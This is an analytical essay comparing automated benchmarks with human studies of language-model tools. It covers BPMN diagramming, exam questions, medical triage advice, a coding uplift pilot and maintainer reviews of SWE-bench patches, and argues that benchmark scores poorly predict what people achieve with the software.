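Lauer and colleagues present their findings as things that automated metrics miss. A benchmark can miss a quality for two reasons. The quality may be unmeasured, meaning that a program could score it from the software's behaviour but nobody has included it in the test. Better tasks and scoring can fix this. Or the quality may be unmeasurable by a benchmark because it depends on what a person understands, feels or has to do, and a benchmark runs without that person. Assessing it then requires a different kind of study.

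Response time is the clearest example of something a program can measure. Licardo, Tanković and Etinger (2025), in *BPMN Assistant*, timed another diagramming tool, in which the language model edits a diagram with short commands such as "add element" instead of rewriting the whole file. Edits took an average of 20 seconds with commands and 36 seconds with rewriting.

Each model also received 40 requests to change an existing diagram, as a test for unwanted edits. An edit counted as a failure if it damaged the rest of the diagram. A program rejected broken files, then an expert checked whether the remaining edits made the requested change. The best model succeeded 85% of the time. A person who builds a long process in pieces needs many edits to succeed, and if successes are independent, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

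Such tests are uncommon because researchers have mostly studied the model's first reply. *Conversational Process Model Redesign* (2025) reports that the field concentrates on single prompts and has done little work on continuing exchanges between user and model. Safan and Köpke knew of no other team that had evaluated both its tool's initial diagrams and its feedback loop.

The tests lack long descriptions. The longest text in the benchmark by Kourani and colleagues had 230 words, and Safan and Köpke left out descriptions of more than 500 words because reading them would have overburdened their expert reviewers. An automated grader doesn't have this limit. Once somebody had drawn correct diagrams for some long processes, a program could plot the score against text length. It could also submit each description once as a whole and once in pieces, to measure how much chunking helps.

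The benchmark of 17 models already covers part of the complaint about conventions. The 16 notation rules that Lauer and colleagues score include the one their KICoPro participants mentioned, that each task should have one arrow in and one arrow out. An organisation's own rules are harder to check only because the organisation must supply them. Once it has written down that every label starts with a verb, a short program can check a thousand diagrams for this.

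Clarifying questions may seem to require a human partner, but researchers have found several ways to test for them:

- For *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers wrote 12 deliberately vague sentences about business processes and told the models to ask whenever something was unclear. They then recorded whether each model asked a question or went ahead and produced rules.
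- *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) starts from the fact that a model can turn the same text into several valid diagrams that behave differently in simulation. Large differences between repeated attempts are a sign that the text has more than one reading.
- In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), a model may ask up to 3 or up to 10 questions before it rewrites a programming task. A second model then converts the text into a formal specification, so the researchers can check whether the questions led to a better result.

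A benchmark does not capture users' confusion about how to phrase a request, because it starts with a request that somebody has already written. A program could submit ten wordings of the same process and measure how much the diagrams vary. That would show how much the wording matters, but not whether an office manager would think of a wording that works well, or how many attempts she would make before giving up.

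Chunking has a similar limit. A program can measure the improvement in the diagram, but not the user's mental effort in dividing a process and keeping track of the parts. The KICoPro study didn't measure that effort either. Lauer and colleagues inferred it from what people told them, without a questionnaire on mental load. Licardo and colleagues mention that the evaluation of a similar tool, BPMNGen, did assess cognitive load in controlled studies.

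Most of the seven themes have a side that a program could record and another that depends on people.

| What participants noticed | What a program could record | What still depends on people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not knowing how to phrase a request | How much the diagram varies with the wording | Whether users find a wording that works |
| Slow responses | Seconds per reply | How long a wait disrupts their work |
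| Poor results on long descriptions | Score at each length of text | Which omissions would cause trouble |
| Splitting text into chunks | How much the diagram improves | The mental effort |
| Unwanted edits | Parts that changed without a request | Whether users notice, and the work of checking |
| No clarifying questions | Whether the software asks when the text is vague | Whether the questions are worth answering |
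| Broken conventions | Share of the rules that a diagram follows | What the house rules are, and when to break them |

The right-hand column often contains the criterion, meaning the level that counts as good enough. A stopwatch can measure 20 seconds, but only people who do the work can say whether that is too slow. They may disagree, because somebody who draws diagrams all day will probably have less patience than a manager who needs one a month.

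### How well the paper's conclusion holds up

Lauer and colleagues write that their findings lead to design implications that "can only be identified through human-centered evaluation". Earlier work from the same project contradicts this for several of the themes. In *From Theory to Practice*, Pfeiffer, Rombach and colleagues (2025) reported technical experiments with a prototype chat environment for drawing BPMN diagrams. The models often left out paths through a process, failed to make all the changes a request called for and took too long for a live conversation. These faults closely resemble three of the seven themes, and the researchers found them without a focus group.

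The chatbot's failure to ask questions was also only partly a discovery. DFKI had announced in 2024 that the chatbot would work by asking them. The participants' experience showed that the prototype fell short of this goal and that professionals minded, but a developer could have found the shortfall in an hour by entering a few vague sentences and comparing the responses with the project's list of aims.

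The study also lacks the comparison its conclusion requires. The researchers ran no benchmark on KICoPro, and they don't say which language model it used. Their benchmark of 17 models tested the models on their own, outside the product. KICoPro might therefore have scored badly on an automated test with long descriptions and repeated edits, in which case the two methods would have given similar results. To find out, somebody would have to apply both methods to the same version of the software and compare the faults each found.

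Safan and Köpke checked 18 of their chatbot's diagrams, and all 18 had a correct file format and used the notation correctly. When a model wrote BPMN files directly, only 4 of 18 passed the format check and 5 passed the notation check. Yet the experts' median rating for the correctness of the chatbot's initial diagrams was 5 out of 7, so the correct notation did not persuade them that the content was right. The checks covered only form, so this result isn't evidence against benchmarks in general. A test that compared the diagrams with a reference might have found the same content errors as the experts.

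Lauer and colleagues evaluated their own system. Developers usually have a reason to make their product look good, which makes the poor trust scores more believable. But they also argued for human-centred evaluation, and a list of serious problems found by users helps that argument. They sorted the remarks into themes themselves and reported no check by an independent analyst. They also didn't name the participants' employer, and the project's partners included a software firm and a consultancy, so a reader can't tell whether the participants had any stake in the tool.

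The paper describes all five participants as working extensively with BPMN, but its table shows that P1 and P3 work with it less than one day a week. This weakens the claim that all five were experts more than it weakens the findings. For example, P1 and P3 both complained about long descriptions, but so did P4, who works with BPMN four or five days a week. P5 works with BPMN as often as P4 but uses chatbots less than one day a week, the least of the five. P5's low scores could therefore reflect an expert's high standards or a lack of practice with chatbots.

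Another weakness is that the participants filled in the questionnaires after discussing the tool's faults together for hours. Their close agreement about reliability may partly reflect that discussion. Questionnaires completed individually before the meeting would have been better evidence.

Some of the complaints were about known gaps. The researchers had told participants in advance that KICoPro did not fully support lanes, message flows and some annotations, so two weeks of trials weren't needed to discover that lanes were missing. The researchers have since addressed technical limitations such as this one. The lack of any warning about elements the software can't draw is a separate fault. Adding lanes doesn't fix it, because the next user may ask for another unsupported element.

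These objections mean the word "only" should be dropped, but much of the study still stands. Five people who use process diagrams at work ran into these problems with a real tool, so the problems exist, even if they aren't common. No benchmark of finished requests could have revealed the confusion about phrasing or the burden of chunking, though both findings rest on the participants' own accounts.

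The experiments by Pfeiffer and colleagues show missing paths, failed edits and slow replies as three separate defects. The participants' accounts suggest how one leads to another. When a long description gives an incomplete diagram, the user splits the description up, waits for more replies and makes more edits, each of which may damage what is already there. A developer with time to fix only one thing therefore has a reason to improve how the tool handles long descriptions, since that would also spare users much of the waiting and checking.

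## Do benchmark scores predict how well people do with the software?

The KICoPro study had no benchmark scores to compare with the professionals' experience, but researchers have made such comparisons for exam questions and medical advice. They gave a set of problems to a model alone, then to people who could consult it. In both cases, the model's own score poorly predicted how well people did with its help.

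### Turning benchmark questions into conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) started with MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They picked questions on physics, moral judgement and three levels of mathematics. In one of these, the person answering must choose which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not become 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. After removing questions with errors, they had 396.

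The benchmark gives the model the full question with its four options, whereas the experiment gave these to a person, who had to consult a chatbot and could type whatever they liked. The main study had 650 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Each answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, which ran on either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned $5 plus ten cents for every correct answer.

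About half the participants went straight to the chatbot for those nine questions. The others had to give their own answer first, so that Chang and colleagues could see how the chatbot changed it. The researchers suspected that answering first might also change how people used the chatbot, so they kept both versions.

The researchers then tested the models without people, putting each question to each model 50 times in each format. In the usual format, the model may reply only with a letter from A to D, so it can't write out its working. In the second format, free text, the model could reply in any form, and GPT-4o identified which option the model had chosen. Free text is closer to what a chatbot user sees.

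### How far apart the scores were

The letter-only score differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points across ten combinations of model and subject. Letting the model write out its reasoning in free text reduced the average difference to 10 points, and this change required no human participants. A developer who wants a benchmark to predict users' results should start by letting the model answer as it would in the product.

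The remaining difference was uneven. In mathematics, GPT-4o alone did well, people alone did badly, and people using GPT-4o scored in between. Llama was much weaker at mathematics, but people using it did about as well as it did alone. As a result, the 25-point gap between the two models on the free-text benchmark shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 among those who answered before using it. GPT-4o still scored higher, whereas the models' ranking had reversed in Lee and colleagues' nutrition quiz. Chang and colleagues point out that the smaller gap could change which model a company should choose. A small model that runs on the user's own device may be the better choice if users lose only a few points of accuracy.

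Results for single questions were even harder to predict. The correlation between a model's free-text accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The model's score therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in users' accuracy between questions. Each question had only a few assisted answers, which makes the results noisy and lowers the correlation. But Chang and colleagues calculated that noise alone would have left a correlation of at least 0.88 if people with the model were as accurate as the model by itself.

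The benchmark was even worse at predicting how much people would improve with help, with a correlation of about 0.26. A formula that combined the model's accuracy with the accuracy of unaided people did better, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63. Even a developer who knows how well the model and the users each do alone can't reliably predict how well they will do together.

### What users left out and what they caught

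In Chang and colleagues' study, only 34% of conversations went as the benchmark assumes, with the user repeating the question almost word for word, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. Another instance of GPT-4o labelled the conversations, so this figure depends on the accuracy of its labels.

To find out how conversations introduce errors, the researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly all 50 times when tested alone but that a user got wrong with its help. In most of the more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model did not give the user the correct answer. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. In the other 36%, it gave the correct answer but the user did not use it.

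The main cause seems to be what people typed. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first real message was not a close copy of the question. Often it was a related question with something important missing. For example, someone with the rounding problem might ask how to round to the nearest hundred and get a correct explanation that never mentions 559.

With a model's help, users also correctly answered some questions that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. Chang and colleagues found that the model gave the right answer in nearly half of these conversations, which suggests that the user's wording or follow-up questions had helped. In the others, the user chose correctly without having received the right answer. Some of those users were probably lucky, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

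Overall, the chatbots helped more than they harmed. When people answered first and then consulted the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

These two effects explain why the gap between the models narrowed. GPT-4o made few mistakes for users to catch, so vague requests mostly lowered its results. Users did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. Llama made more mistakes, and its users did worse than Llama alone on 39% of questions and better on 44%.

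The participants answered about a dozen questions in a row that someone else had written, for ten cents a question. People with a problem of their own may try harder. But they may also leave out more, because they rarely have the problem written out for them. These participants had a complete, carefully worded question on the screen and could have repeated it to the chatbot. Chang and colleagues also used the conversations to train a simulated user, because experiments of this size are expensive to repeat.

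### Medical advice for the public

Vague requests matter more when they concern a person's health. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) The participants read descriptions of medical problems and imagined having them at home. In one description, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

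For each scenario, participants had to choose between looking after themselves, booking a routine appointment with a general practitioner, seeking urgent primary care, going to an emergency department and calling an ambulance. They also had to name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

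The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each had a chat window connected to a different one of three models, GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, the last of which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

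| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant names a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | About 47% (estimate) |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
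| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference |

The estimate for the control group comes from an odds ratio. The odds that a control participant named a relevant condition were 1.76 times the odds for participants with a model. If a third of the assisted answers named one, the odds for that group were 0.5. The control group's odds were then 1.76 × 0.5 = 0.88, which is a probability of 0.88/1.88, or about 47%.

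People given a model were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and no better at choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all answers gave the right level, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

The contrast between roughly 95% for the models and under 34.5% for their users probably overstates how much worse the users did. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong conditions carried no penalty. This favoured long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer test because everyone had to pick just one. On that measure the models alone averaged 56.3%, about 12 points above the best assisted group, and the difference between Llama 3 and its users was not statistically significant. The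 scoring problem affects the comparison between assisted and control participants less, because both groups were people filling in the same form.

### Where the correct answers were lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, although they had almost always found one when given the full scenario. Participants left half or more of these correct suggestions out of their final answers. Command R+ scored lowest of the three models when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than the others in conversation. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be due to chance.

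The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to say.

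The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones as participants gave more details. In another conversation, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Although the study was conducted entirely in the UK, one participant was given part of a US phone number and advised to call Australia's emergency line.

The most worrying example is the sudden headache scenario, which the doctors had written to describe a bleed around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of such a bleed and something a doctor would have asked about. The case is therefore at least partly another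 example of missing information, although Bean and colleagues present it as inconsistency in the model.

This is an interaction breakdown, a misunderstanding that the user has to repair or work around. It is an especially dangerous kind because the first participant got a fluent, sensible-looking reply that gave no sign a detail was missing. Some participants did notice mistakes and correct them, as one did when Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone. Thirty conversations are enough to show that such breakdowns and corrections happen, but too few to show how often.

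People's opinions of the software were a poor guide to how well they had done with it. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had been no better at choosing the level of care and worse at identifying the conditions. Two participants explained their choices by describing the model as if it were a person; one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

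### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether automated tests would have revealed the problem. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

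Exam scores and people's results were largely unrelated. Chance may explain part of this, because each scenario had 6 to 40 exam questions, and a score based on six questions is very imprecise. A more basic reason to expect a weak relationship is that an exam question presents the relevant facts together, so it doesn't test whether a model can get those facts from a worried person who doesn't know which ones matter.

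A test with simulated patients comes closer to a real consultation. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to play the patient using everyday language, and had it consult each of the three models until it could answer the two questions. They ran 300 of these conversations.

The simulated patients did better than the real participants, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 model-scenario combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did, whereas real participants given the same scenario disagreed with one another.

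The simulation also did not show which scenarios would cause trouble. When the simulated score for the level of care was 10 points higher on one scenario than another, the real participants' score tended to be only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real scores. These estimates have wide margins of error because there were ten scenarios per model. But a company that relied on this simulation would have thought its product safer than it was and looked for problems in the wrong places. The result applies to one model playing the patient under one set of instructions, so it doesn't rule out a better simulation.

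### Does the medical result still hold?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three they tested. They acknowledge this and describe their results as a lower bound on performance. They add that it is unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap between what the model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

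Their figures suggest that newer models could help most in the conversation itself, if they are better at noticing that something is missing and asking about it. More medical knowledge could do little to improve how often models name a relevant condition, because the old models already did so about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario. It could do more for the choice of care, which the old models got right just over half the time.

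A second objection is that nobody in the study was ill. The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario, without the fear or urgency of a real emergency. It is hard to tell how this affected the results. Someone in pain can say exactly where it hurts and has much more reason to keep asking until the advice makes sense. But the participants could consult a full written list of their symptoms, which real patients can't, and fear may make people describe things less clearly. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which may have favoured the control group because good information about them is easy to find online. For a rare disease, a model might have a larger advantage over a search engine.

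The most practically important objection concerns the interface. The participants had a plain chat window and had to decide what to tell it. Doctors instead take a history, asking about what they need to know because patients often can't tell which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history alone agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

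The same paper argues that evaluators usually start too late, after somebody has turned the patient's complaint into a clear problem. It describes a test of whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice, with and without a short instruction to guide its first contact with the patient. A developer can run such a test automatically and use it to improve the product's instructions. The test can't show whether patients understand the questions, answer them accurately or follow the advice, so a new version of the product would still need a trial with people.

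A trial of a newer model with doctors wouldn't answer this question either. *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated) describes a randomised study from April 2026 in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases: two with ordinary reference sources, two with a chat window for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Such a trial can show whether the model helps physicians, but physicians already know which details to report and can recognise a poor suggestion, abilities that many of the Oxford participants lacked.

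### When people with a better model worked faster

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, found a clear benefit from a better model. All participants had the same task of speeding up a program that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further on new examples). METR randomly assigned them to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active human time.

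People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This speed-up is in the hours people worked, not in how fast the finished program ran.

Every participant in the pilot had an AI model, which avoided a problem with METR's earlier experiments on software developers. More and more developers had declined to take part in those experiments because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). But without a group working unaided, the pilot can't show how much either model helped compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, and METR published it as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research.

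Fable 5 is also the stronger of the two when the models work alone. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5's work was at least as good as a human's on 15.8% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, compared with 4.17% for Opus 4.6. People judged the work, so this is not an automated benchmark. The models ran inside different software, and the projects differed from METR's task. Fable 5 did better in both studies, but there is no way to convert its nearly fourfold lead on the Remote Labor Index into an expected saving of time on METR's task.

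Several features of METR's task probably made it easier for people to benefit from the model. Most of the information the model needed was in the program, so participants had much less to explain than someone describing an illness. They could also run the program after each change to see whether it was faster, without having to judge the model's reasoning. A wrong suggestion would waste some of their time, but they would usually discover the mistake, whereas patients may not discover one until much later, if at all.

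Another possible explanation is that Fable 5 did most of the work. Coding models can edit and run a program themselves, and the measure counted only the time people spent. Users have less effect on the result, good or bad, when the software does more without them. If participants mainly read messages and approved changes, the result would depend largely on what the model could do alone, and a good benchmark of similar tasks might have predicted it.

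### When a better model helps

The medical study's figures give a rough estimate of how much a better model would help. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of the answers the models gave alone and in 69% of their conversations with participants. At most 34.5% of participants named one. If a perfect model raised the first figure to 100%, but people described their symptoms and chose between its suggestions exactly as before, the share of conversations with a relevant condition would rise to about 72%, and the participants' score would rise by only about 2 points, to about 36%.

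The estimate changes if the new model is better at the other steps. Suppose it asked enough questions for a relevant condition to come up in 95% of conversations. If people still took up only half of the correct suggestions, their score would rise to about 48%, close to the estimate for the control group. For their score to rise well above that, the software would also have to help them choose, perhaps by suggesting fewer conditions and explaining which one best fits their symptoms. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the steps affect one another and some participants may have named a condition that the model never mentioned.

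Switching to a model with a higher benchmark score is most likely to help users when the current model's mistakes are what holds them back. It helps less when users leave out information the software needs, when they can't recognise or test a good result, or when they already catch most of the current model's errors. In the last case, a better model may still save them the effort of checking, which a measure of accuracy would not show.

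Before a company pays for a stronger model, it can read a sample of failed conversations to find out what caused the failures. Suppose an assistant answers employees' questions about leave. If an employee in Dublin says where she works and still gets the Munich rules, the search or the model is at fault, and a benchmark with the right questions can help the company choose a replacement. If she never mentions Dublin, it may be better to have the assistant ask where she works or look up her office in the personnel records.

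## Do professionals accept work that passes automated tests?

Running a program shows whether it works, but working code can still be hard to read, break another part of the program or depart from the project's conventions. The project's maintainers have to maintain that code, so they may reject a change that passes every test. METR measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding benchmark until early 2026.

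### From a bug report to a pass

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Anyone can read these projects' code and propose a change, called a pull request. A project's maintainers review the pull request and either ask for revisions or merge it into the project's code.

Each task begins with an issue, usually a bug report or a feature request, that somebody resolved years ago with a pull request. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and writes its own change. A program then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The change must pass every test in both sets.

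OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company made SWE-bench Verified from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from that review.

Tests can pass a bad change (a false pass) or fail a good one (a false failure). Which changes count as bad depends on what the tests are meant to measure. Clumsy code that removes a bug should pass if the tests are meant to measure whether the bug is gone, but it may be a false pass if they are meant to measure whether the project would merge the change.

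### What the maintainers accepted

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All but 31 of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they weren't told which changes came from people.

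The reviewers worked on GitHub, where the projects handle real pull requests. For each change, they either accepted it or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge.

The models' acceptance rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below their test pass rate. But the maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though all of these had passed the tests and had previously been accepted into the same projects. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. The adjustment reduced the average gap to 24.2 points.

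The two gaps together imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their changes on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the changes that passed, or about 42% after adjustment. In its summary, METR describes the adjusted result as "roughly half".

### What the adjustment assumes

Dividing by 68% treats every refusal of a human-written change as reviewer noise, meaning that a different maintainer, or the same one on another day, might have accepted it. It also assumes that maintainers wrongly refuse good AI-written changes equally often and never accept bad ones. Under these assumptions, the share of AI-written changes that are good, q, satisfies 0.68q = 0.34, which gives 50%. If maintainers also accept one bad change in ten, the equation becomes 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.34, and q falls to about 41%.

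Some of the refusals may also have been right, because the human-written changes were old and a project's standards can rise. In that case, the adjustment is too generous to the models, and the true gap is closer to 35 points than to 24. However, METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised some changes their own projects had merged. If they accepted these more readily, the 68% acceptance rate is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

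The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on 47 human-written changes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score of the model in METR's example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. Even with a baseline of 55%, the average gap would be about 16 points, so an unlucky sample can't explain all of it.

### Why maintainers turned changes down

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. The mildest was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or a style that didn't follow the project's standards. The next was that the change broke other code in the project. The most serious was that the change didn't fix the reported problem or had bugs of its own, even though it had passed the tests.

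The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus had about the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures involved only code quality. Neither the tests nor the maintainers' yes-or-no decisions would have shown this progress by themselves. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the recent Anthropic models.

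Many of the rejected changes were close to acceptable. The maintainers rated the average human-written change as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and rated about 85% of these changes at 80% or more. When METR counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the gap came from changes that needed only a little more work.

Maintainers' taste can't account for the bugs, and other researchers have found false passes without asking maintainers at all. For *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), researchers built a tool called PatchDiff, which writes new tests to find inputs on which a model's fix and the original human fix behave differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such work, gives the results for 877 changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified:

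- 68 failed when the researchers ran all of the project's own tests, since the benchmark runs only some of them.
- 260 behaved differently from the human fix on at least one input, and 215 of these had passed the project's full tests.
- Of 77 changes with such differences that people examined by hand, 22 were wrong, 4 were right and 51 remained uncertain.

The 68 clear failures are about 8% of the total, far fewer than the maintainers refused. Nobody can give an exact rate of false passes because some cases are uncertain. Sometimes the issue doesn't specify what should happen for an unusual input, and sometimes the human fix changed some behaviour by accident, so behaving differently from that fix isn't necessarily a fault.

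*SWE-ABS* (2026) finds that the tests may never run the lines that a change affects, or may run them and accept a result that only looks right. To strengthen the tests, the researchers deliberately write wrong fixes that pass the existing ones, then add tests that catch those fixes.

People also let flaws through. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the AI-written pull requests studied, all of which reorganised existing code. Many of the merged requests caused new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors and poor style, though they often also removed old ones. Pylint warnings can be trivial, but projects also merged some changes that triggered warnings from a security checker, with no visible discussion of those warnings.

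### When tests fail a good change

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and judged that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one issue. However, METR didn't choose the 31 changes at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost a fifth.

OpenAI's o3 model attempted every task in SWE-bench Verified 64 times. To look for false failures where they were most likely, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks (about 82).

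The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, a diagram-drawing tool had to be changed to read the type labels in Python code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix failed if its author had chosen another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one task was based on a pull request that fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

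The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which a strong model often failed and which are therefore more likely to have faulty tests. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of all 500, but the true share is probably higher because nobody audited the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks had faults.

The two studies' findings are compatible because they examined different sets of changes. OpenAI started from tasks that models failed, so it was bound to find mostly false failures. METR's maintainers mainly saw changes that had passed, so they found mostly false passes. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because false failures lower the scores of models that write good code in their own way, while false passes raise the scores of models that write bad code.

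### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI found that models could also pass an unfair test by reproducing an answer from their training data. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task, and each of the three could reproduce part of the original fix or the exact task wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identification number.

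GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this setting around the version used in the task. Even a better programmer would probably have failed the task if they had never seen the project.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped publishing its SWE-bench Verified scores, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

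| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that OpenAI examined closely | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Tasks with serious faults | About 82 | 200 according to AI agents and a researcher, 249 according to engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | About 30% |

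This audit also found tests that checked too little of the requested feature. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review, so the AI agents were worse at detecting what the tests left out.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are faulty, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%. At least ten of the 80 points would then have come from faulty tasks, where the model may have passed a test that was too easy, guessed a hidden requirement or reproduced a fix from its training data.

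OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, instead of taking tasks from old pull requests. Maintainers and contributors wrote those pull requests for each other, often after a long discussion, with tests meant to check one particular fix. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) also asks whoever publishes a score to publish the results of any audit, the requirements hidden in the tests, the checks for leaked answers and a separate score on the sound tasks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't release its verdicts on individual tasks after either audit.

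### How far METR's result reaches

A refusal in METR's study was a request for revisions, but the models had no chance to make them. A human contributor would normally correct the code in response to the comments and resubmit it. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. It also warns that the 68% doesn't allow a fair comparison of people with AI, because people wrote those changes under different conditions.

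The reviews were somewhat artificial. Projects usually run automated checks on every pull request, but METR couldn't run them on such old versions of the code. Maintainers knew only that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook the absence of tests that a project would normally require, so in this respect they were more lenient than usual.

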